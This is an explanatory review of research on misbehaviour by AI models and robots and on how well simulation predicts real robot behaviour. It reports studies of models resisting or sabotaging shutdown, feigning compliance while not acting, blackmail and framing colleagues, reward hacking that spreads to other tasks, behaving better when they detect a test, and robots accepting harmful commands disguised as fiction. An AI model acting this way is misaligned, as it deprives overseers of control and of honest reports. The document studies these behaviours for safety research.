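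They then placed the model in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could get its role expanded by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. An automated auditor supplied about a hundred more scenarios. The overall score averages ten measures of misbehaviour, and higher scores are worse. Five separately trained models that cheated scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models trained on the same environment with its loopholes closed.

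*Inoculation prompting* prevented the spread by adding a short statement to the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but in the other situations it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The method may not be dependable, because Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit in an earlier replication with other models. When a model learns by imitation, such a prompt can also weaken the cheating itself. With two of the four prompts tried in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a small Qwen model trained only on answers that cheated still ended up better at the coding tasks than before training.

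Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then described cheating favorably and continued to do so when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the models that weren't trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. There were four runs with the documents and five without. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would rank as the four worst by chance only once in 126 times.

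The researchers think the model had already learned to associate cheating with bad character, and that the documents did not remove this association. A further test supports this explanation. When they wrote documents linking cheating to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat also took on those views. The spread therefore seems to depend on the text a model was trained on. The football and racing policies were not trained on any text, so cheating could not lead to wider misbehaviour in them this way, but it could in a planner built on a language model.

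Coding tests are a poor substitute for games of deception. A model that learns to bluff at poker is playing by the rules, and those rules may act like an inoculation prompt by making the deception acceptable in context. This is a guess, but an experimenter could test it by training one model on a bluffing game and another on an equally difficult game without bluffing, then giving both the trading assistant's job.

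### A robot dog and its off switch

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes the most direct test of an unwanted tendency in a robot. Palisade, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave a language model control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and sent movement commands. A large red button in the room was labelled as the dog's shutdown switch. If someone pressed it, the dog would shut down at the model's next action.

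In 52 of 100 simulated trials and 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog, the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the software responsible for it. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

Ten trials are too few to show whether the physical body made a difference. The model resisted in three of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, a range that includes the simulated result. The physical trials do establish that the behaviour can occur on hardware. But they used only one task, so they can't show whether the model would resist in the same way during other tasks, such as fetching a parcel.

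The model reportedly resisted shutdown by changing software, which it could have done without a robot body. The body mattered mainly because its camera let the model learn that someone had pressed the button. The set-up also let the model decide what to do between the press and the shutdown, and gave it access to the relevant code. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors would not have given it that decision or that access.

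The experiment also doesn't connect the behaviour to a particular kind of training. Researchers could test for a connection by having two versions of the same model control the robot dog, one that had learned to cheat on coding tests and one trained with the loopholes closed. If the first version interfered with the button more often, the tendency would have spread from programming to controlling a robot. Neither Palisade nor Jose and Stastny ran that comparison.

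### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

The robot dog experiment followed an argument about similar tests on computers. In those tests, Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* in July 2025. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran it 1,000 times with each version of the instructions. Under the original instructions, the model went straight to the shutdown in only 7 per cent of attempts, though they counted even trying to submit its answers early as a failure. The figure rose to 84 per cent when they told the model in advance to comply with any shutdown message, and to 100 per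 cent when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else.

Compliance stayed at 100 per cent when Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that the machine would be wiped and the model replaced by a newer one. The same wording worked for o3 and o4-mini. All three models also always complied when they received the order after finishing the maths. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted then too. The researchers concluded that the models had received two conflicting orders and could not tell which mattered more. They classed the result as evidence of accident risk, where nobody intends the harm, rather than of a model with goals of its own.

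Even with zero failures in 1,000 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Another weakness of the test is that the model often suspected the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Its written reasoning raised this possibility in a third of its failures to comply under the original instructions, and in 89 per cent of its failures after an advance warning.

A reader commented on the post that the clear instruction had only hidden the problem. The reader argued that a model works out that being switched off would stop it from finishing, which is the instrumental convergence Bostrom described, and then obeys because it currently gives more weight to explicit orders. Developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish one task differs from seeking to survive in general, and that the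 test showed only the first. The full compliance after the maths was finished supports that reply. But a robot guard's patrol has no natural end, so resisting shutdown to finish it would be enough to cause trouble.

Palisade answered more fully in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Eight of the thirteen interfered at least once in 1,000 trials when given no instruction about shutdown, as ScienceAlert reported, and six did when told to allow it. Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless told to avoid it.

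The two teams disagree more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. Both found that small changes in wording had large effects, and in the DeepMind researchers' set-up, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's own. This sensitivity to wording counts against the models having a strong drive to survive, but a robot's owner would still have to find the right wording before it was needed. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. A robot manufacturer would probably put it in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules.

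### Newer models, ordered to stop

Both models and methods have changed since those tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted an order to stop into recordings of software agents at work, then recorded how seven models responded across 63,000 tests. Each model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the order came from its authorised operator.

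Most models stopped nearly every time. The overall failure rate was between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent, depending on the set of tasks. On one set, Terminal-Bench, the team also ran 300 tests per model without the signature check, and planted 32 unauthorised stop orders per model in files the model would read while working.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available (%) | Failed to stop, no check (%) | Stopped for an unauthorised order |
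|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's failures disappeared when it could check who was asking, so the 23 per cent probably reflects caution more than stubbornness. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely failed without the check, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests. A guard robot with a red button has the same problem, since a burglar can press the button too. A robot that stops for anyone is a poor guard, but it may ignore its owner if it decides for itself whose press counts.

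But doubt about the source does not explain every failure. On recorded conversations with real developers, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had verified from the signature that the order was genuine. These amount to fewer than 200 cases in 21,000. A common stated reason was that the task came first or was almost done. In one test, Kimi confirmed the order and then asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. Biyani and colleagues caution that such statements don't establish a model's real motive. In half of the failures on another set of tasks, the model gave no reason.

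A different test produced much higher rates. In *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated person asked an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, report its own mistake or pass its work to a replacement. Across fifteen models, the agents acted to protect themselves in 26.4 per cent of episodes. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the latter had hardly ever disobeyed a plain order to stop in Biyani and colleagues' tests.

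The gap between 64 per cent and about 1 per cent for one model arises partly because Zhang and colleagues count arguing and stalling as self-preservation, and partly because their scenarios leave the decision to the agent and include pressures that the designers expected to make resistance more likely. The agent blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of episodes when it faced deletion and in 12 per cent when it faced a restriction instead. The threat of deletion had made no difference in the DeepMind test, but there the model had an unambiguous order. An owner telling a robot to stop resembles the DeepMind test, while an owner asking a robot whether it ought to be replaced resembles the scenarios of Zhang and colleagues.

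In 43 per cent of self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but its action log showed that it never took the step it had promised or reported. Anyone testing whether a robot shuts down should therefore check whether its motors have lost power, rather than rely on what the model writes.

### Recognising danger

A robot with no unwanted tendencies can still hurt someone if it does not realise that its actions are dangerous. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise physical danger, using ASIMOV-2.0, a set of questions based on American hospital injury records and on safety limits for robots. In one written scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, judge its severity, and decide whether a proposed action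 would help.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of the time, identified the type of injury in 92 per cent of the written scenarios on average. They were worse at judging what an action would do, and the best score was 74 per cent. When they watched a generated video instead of reading a description, accuracy fell by 27 points for Claude, 40 for GPT-5 and less for Gemini. Gemini also had to pick the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. It came within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of the videos, though an error of half a second can matter in situations such as a child reaching for a pan.

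The models did worst at applying a robot's physical limits to a picture. A prompt might state that each arm can carry 10 kilograms, or that the gripper is a simple clamp, and then ask the model to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, 39 to 75 per cent of the answers included something the limits ruled out. Limits on the gripper caused the most errors, perhaps because web text contains much less about what a particular clamp can hold than about the risks pills pose to children.

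Ordinary engineering can reduce these failures. Jindal and colleagues trained a robot planning model on just 200 more pictures. The training included worked examples of listing each object and checking it against the rule, and a penalty for pointing at a forbidden object. The model's violation rate fell below that of every other model they tested. The figures are also more than a year old. In July 2026 Hansen and Xu reported that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume only when the area is clear.

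Small models did worse than large ones on several of the questions. GPT-5 mini, for example, was 20 points less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the injury. Robots often need a small model on board because a large one answers too slowly, so they may be less able to notice the child.

### Thirty-one errands for a Unitree Go2

Physical trials can also show how often a robot fails for reasons unrelated to its aims. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) connected Anthropic's Fable 5 to a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The model could request a picture from the front camera and order the robot to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The team wrote 31 errands for it in a furnished laboratory and an office. They report that it succeeded in 21, partly succeeded in 1 and failed in 8, and that a camera fault ended the other. They chose the errands to find weaknesses,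 so the success rate does not estimate how well the robot would do in general.

The model was good at understanding what people wanted. One errand was to go to a purple mouse pad if 1 + 1 is 3 and otherwise to a piece of yellow tape, and the model went to the tape. It also picked out a person by their white shoes and recognised the robot's reflection in a glass door.

The failures happened because the robot's body extends well behind its camera, so the camera has a clear view past a doorway while the rear is still in it. In one trial, the model turned as soon as the camera was through, and the robot's rear caught on the wall. In another trial of the same errand, it drove all the way through before turning and reached its target. In a kitchen doorway, the model worked out that the unseen rear was stuck and freed it with small turns. The model could therefore reason about the robot's body,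 but it did not do so reliably.

On another errand, the model ordered a turn of about 90 degrees, but the robot turned only about 11. The software reported the requested turn rather than the actual one, so the model set off in the wrong direction until somebody stopped it. The same flaw had appeared in simulation. A review of 18 failed runs by Claude Opus 5.5 found that in ten of them the agent had ordered moves that were silently blocked. Better reporting by the software would fix much of this without changing the model.

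The model also had difficulty keeping track of things. When asked to turn right after the second pillar, it lost count as pillars passed out of view and turned after the third.

Zhou and colleagues ended several runs by hand and describe no attempt by Fable 5 to prevent it. This doesn't show that Fable 5 would always accept being stopped, because it had no way to resist. Its tools could take pictures and move the robot but couldn't access the robot's software. Palisade's model could change the code that governed its shutdown, and removing that access is a simpler safeguard than finding an instruction that keeps the model from changing the code.

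### Three causes of harm

Security camera footage may not show why a patrol robot controlled by a language model knocked over a child. The cause might be an unwanted tendency, such as continuing a task regardless of what is in the way. The model might also have misread the scene, for example by misidentifying the child as a coat on a chair, or wrongly inferred that the robot had turned. Or a person might have told the robot to do it.

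An investigator could start by reading what the model wrote about its camera images and comparing its commands with what the motors did. If the model never mentioned the child, or was wrong about where the robot was, it probably misunderstood the situation. To test this, the investigator could rerun the scene with a dummy and tell the model in words that a child is there. If the robot now stops, the model had lacked that information. If it keeps walking even though its instructions clearly put people's safety before the patrol, the evidence begins to point to a tendency, and the investigator would then change the errand to see whether the behaviour persists. Cases where the instructions leave the priority open fall between a misunderstanding and a tendency, and the DeepMind researchers would put the results on shutdown there.

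By this test, most of the failures with the Go2 were misunderstandings, and the behavior of Palisade's robot dog is the best candidate for an unwanted tendency. The beach-ball robot in Anthropic's experiment nearly ran into a table because its operators had miscalculated, so that case fits none of the three.

Misuse depends on which requests a model accepts. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows its rules against harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. But refusals trained for chat can fail on robots. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin School and his colleagues found that robots that rejected openly violent commands accepted dangerous ones disguised as fiction. Barez also points out that pouring boiling water takes the same movement over a mug as over a child's hand. A filter that checks only the words of a request, or only the movement,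 can't tell the safe action from the dangerous one.

Misunderstandings, unwanted tendencies and misuse need different remedies, so confusing them could make a robot more dangerous. Better cameras and accurate reports from the motors reduce misunderstandings, but they don't reduce an unwanted tendency and may give the model more opportunities to act on it. Palisade's model could interfere only when it saw someone press the button, so a better camera on the robot dog would have given it more chances. Checking signatures on commands would stop strangers from misusing the robot, but not a malicious owner who holds the key.

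## How well do tests in simulation predict what robots do after release?

If a robot's dangerous behaviour always appeared in simulation first, developers could correct it before the robot was used around people. They can run thousands of simulated trials without putting anyone at risk. But most developers who test robots in simulation want to know which of several policies works best, so the research on how well such tests predict reality is mainly about success rates, and little of it is about danger.

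### Putting five policies in order

Researchers usually run several policies both in the simulator and on the robot, then check whether they rank in the same order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) did this with five vision-language-action models on tabletop tasks. The table gives the results when the researchers changed how the scene looked, such as by changing the lighting or blurring the image. REALM and VLA-Arena are simulators.

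| Policy | Rank on the robot | Rank in REALM | Rank in VLA-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| π0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| π0-FAST | 5 | 3 | 2 |

*Spearman's rank correlation* turns each comparison into one number:

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n · (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and −1 if one reverses the other, and guessing would give 0 on average. For REALM, the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, so their squares add up to 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. For VLA-Arena, the squares add up to 20 and ρ is 0.

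With only five policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would do at least as well as REALM more than one time in six, because 21 of the 120 possible orders have a rank correlation of 0.6 or more with the order on the robot. That order is also uncertain, because each policy had only five real attempts at each task under each kind of change.

Ranks also ignore how far apart the policies are. If a simulator swaps two neighbours in a list of five, ρ is 0.9, whether their real success rates are 80 and 78 per cent or 80 and 40. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that distinguishes these cases. It uses the pairs of policies that the simulator put in the wrong order. Each policy's score is the largest difference in real success rate among the pairs that include it, or zero if there are none, and the measure is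 the average of these scores. The harmless swap of 80 and 78 per cent scores 0.008, and the serious swap of 80 and 40 scores 0.16. Most studies also report the *Pearson correlation*, which is close to 1 when simulated and real success rates lie near a rising straight line.

None of these measures is much use for rare failures. Suppose a better simulator reproduced all five success rates almost perfectly but contained no people, and the best policy closed its gripper on somebody's hand once in 2,000 real attempts. These accidents would lower its real success rate by 0.05 percentage points, too little to affect any correlation, but a robot making 200 attempts a day would cause one every ten days on average. Hardware tests could easily miss the problem too, since 1,000 real trials would have a 61 per cent chance of producing no such accident. As a rule of thumb, if n trials produce no failures,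 the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Simulation can make n very large, but this only helps if the failure can happen in the simulator.

### From SIMPLER to RoboArena

Li and colleagues' simulator, SIMPLER, reproduces two common robot set-ups. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements. Across six policies and three groups of tasks, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.92. However, three of the six policies were the same network at the beginning of training, 15 per cent of the way through and at the end, and any reasonable test should rank those correctly. In simulation, one policy, Octo-Base, was very sensitive to the colour of the arm. To check this on the real robot, they wrapped its arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was more sensitive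 to the change than a rival policy.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested SIMPLER with five newer policies and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.79 for REALM. The robot and tasks were also different, so this doesn't refute the 2024 figure, but it suggests that the figure may not apply to other setups. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), PolaRiS, a simulator that rebuilds real scenes, reported a much stronger correlation than existing simulated benchmarks. *SimFoundry* (2026) then compared PolaRiS with a competing system and found an average correlation of 0.91 for the competing system and more than 0.59 lower for PolaRiS. The correlations that developers measure for their own simulators seem to hold up poorly in later tests by others.

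Briefly training the five policies on data from REALM raised its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, presumably because the simulator's unusual appearance no longer caused the policies to make errors.

Real trials have a similar weakness if they all happen in one laboratory. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), people at seven universities tested seven policies on the same type of arm, choosing their own tasks and scenes. For each comparison they ran two policies without knowing which was which, and said which they preferred. A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking gives each policy a strength, a for one and b for the other, and assumes that

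P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of the task. To check the ranking they got from 612 comparisons, testers ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 attempts in total. The ranking from the comparisons matched the ranking from these full tests considerably better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did.

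Developers have since come to use RoboArena's ranking as the real-world standard for checking simulated tests. The ranking provides little information about danger, however, because a specially trained operator tries each new policy first, ready to intervene, and only policies that pass go out to the other laboratories.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Instead of trusting a simulator or discarding it, developers can measure its error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran a small number of trials twice, once on the robot and once in a matching simulated scene, and many more in simulation only. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real score is

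average score in the extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

If a policy scores 80 per cent in the extra simulations, and the robot does 10 points worse than the simulator in the paired trials, the robot's estimated score is 70 per cent. Running more simulations makes the 80 per cent figure more precise, but not the 10-point difference.

How many hardware trials the method saves depends on whether the simulator can predict individual trials, which is harder than ranking policies. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72 between simulated and real scores, the method saved over a quarter of the hardware trials otherwise needed for an equally precise estimate. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving about a fifth. When Badithela and colleagues left out one of that policy's four starting positions, which had been hard both in simulation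 and in reality, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. Much of the simulator's apparent predictive power had come from distinguishing the hard position from the three easy ones, and it could not predict which attempts from the easy positions would fail. Predicting the occasional failures of a robot that usually works is much the same problem.

### Generated video as a test bed

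Developers also test policies inside world models, which generate the camera images that follow each command. In *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), eight policies ran in generated copies of RoboArena's scenes, and GPT-4o scored the videos on a six-point scale from 0 to 5. The results had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena ranking. With pass-or-fail scoring, the rank correlation was 0.922. Jeon and colleagues say that long tasks with sustained contact are still difficult, because objects have to stay consistent while the robot handles them.

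Several studies have since examined these models' errors, and a common one is to show a robot succeeding when it should fail. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to show a humanoid failing to lift a milk carton but generated a video of it lifting the carton perfectly. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested world models on action sequences that had failed on a real arm. A model trained further on successful demonstrations alone predicted something closer to success for 90 per cent of them. Adding verified failures to the training cut this to 33 per cent. In simulation, the same change also made the model reject more of the actions that worked.

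Simulation doesn't always overestimate success. In *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds real scenes in a conventional simulator, nearly every policy scored 7 to 14 points lower in simulation than on the robot, but the policies still ranked in the right order. A consistent error like that is easy to correct, but an error that depends on the policy is a bigger problem. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated the success of weak policies the most, which made them look closer to good ones.

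How a policy fails matters as much for safety as how often it fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with conventional simulators and a real humanoid. In one example, the policy's success rate fell sharply when a laundry basket was moved, but the world model still predicted success. The team looked for similar abrupt changes in a simulated two-armed benchmark, and the world models underestimated the change in success rate in 95.2 per cent of the tests. Even the model that tracked overall success best was poor at predicting when in a task each policy would fail.

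Some direct evidence shows that generated video can reveal unsafe robot behavior. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team compared generated trials with more than 1,600 real ones and found that the video model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately. The team then edited hazards into the scenes. In the generated videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told to hurry and grab a red block, and left a pair of scissors inside a laptop when told to close it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

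Developers would like to catch mistakes of this kind early, but the team does not say how many predicted dangers failed to appear on the robot, or how many real dangers the videos missed. The generated episodes lasted eight seconds, and in one of them an extra object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

### Waymo on the road

Driverless cars have a far longer record outside the laboratory than any robot arm. Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Alphabet, tests new versions of its driving software in simulations of situations that its cars have met, changing details such as the speed of another car. In 2021 Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per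 cent when it replaced the other driver. This test covers only situations that people got wrong, so it cannot reveal those that people handle easily and the software doesn't.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer on average, though it doesn't show how much simulation contributed compared with road testing or good sensors. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. The 3/n rule applies to miles as well as trials, and Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

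A case from the same month shows what an average can hide. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving on November 11, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a separate incident in which a car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. The department called the intrusions into work zones an imminent hazard. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

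The problem recurred even though Waymo had six months of warning and a great deal of experience with simulation. Similar incidents had occurred on May 18, and the department noted that the pattern had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. The press reports give no simulation results, so it is unclear whether the simulated closures were unrealistic or too few, or whether the cars passed them all.

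### Do machines that share a model fail together?

Three cars in one closure look like a case of shared weights producing a shared mistake. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars has one chance in 1,000 of mishandling a certain kind of closure. The expected number of failures is 1, however the cars' mistakes are related. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more failures is about one in ten million. If all the cars respond identically, there is one chance in 1,000 that all 1,000 fail. In general, for N machines with failure probability p, the variance of the number of failures is

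N · p · (1 − p) if they are independent, and N² · p · (1 − p) if they are identical

An injury rate per mile is an average, so it can be the same for both fleets.

The incident on US 101 is consistent with shared failure but doesn't prove it. The reports don't include how many other Waymo cars passed the closure correctly, or whether one of the three cars was following another. People and rival software can also misread confusing cones. The recurrence after May is better evidence, because it suggests a lasting weakness in the software more than bad luck with three cars. A stronger test would be to send another company's cars past the same closure.

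Machines with the same weights don't always do the same thing. The four-legged robot that Fable 5 steered, for example, got stuck in a doorway in one trial but not in another. Small differences in position or timing can be enough to change the result. A fleet's failures are therefore probably strongly correlated but not identical, with the strongest correlation where every machine meets the same unfamiliar thing. This correlation makes a fault in one car a useful warning about the rest. Waymo acted on such a warning when it stopped freeway rides in states that had not ordered it to.

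### If the model recognises the simulation

All these comparisons assume that the system isn't behaving differently because it has recognised a test. This is a real concern for models that work on computers. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

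Models sometimes behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an employee of an invented company. It did so in 55.1 per cent of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so something else about the cases may explain part of the difference. In the shutdown tests at Google DeepMind, by contrast, Gemini sometimes failed to comply after wondering whether the shutdown message was just part of the puzzle.

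A small control policy cannot reason about whether it is being tested, but it may still respond to how a simulator looks. The image network in the RoboTHOR study separated real rooms from their simulated copies, and the policies that Rathbun and colleagues trained in a tampered simulator behaved normally until a certain object came into view. A general-purpose model could also infer from a crude rendering that nobody can get hurt.

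No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model controlling a robot behaves differently because it recognises a simulation. Palisade's shutdown test on a robot dog comes closest. The team ran it both in simulation and on hardware, but made too few physical trials to compare the two and was not studying recognition. An experimenter could test this by showing the model the same camera images in every trial and telling it in some trials that they came from a simulator and in others from a real room. If the model drove the robot closer to people it believed were simulated, a safety test in that simulator would exaggerate the danger. If the model was more careful when it suspected a test, the test would understate the danger, however many simulated trials were run.
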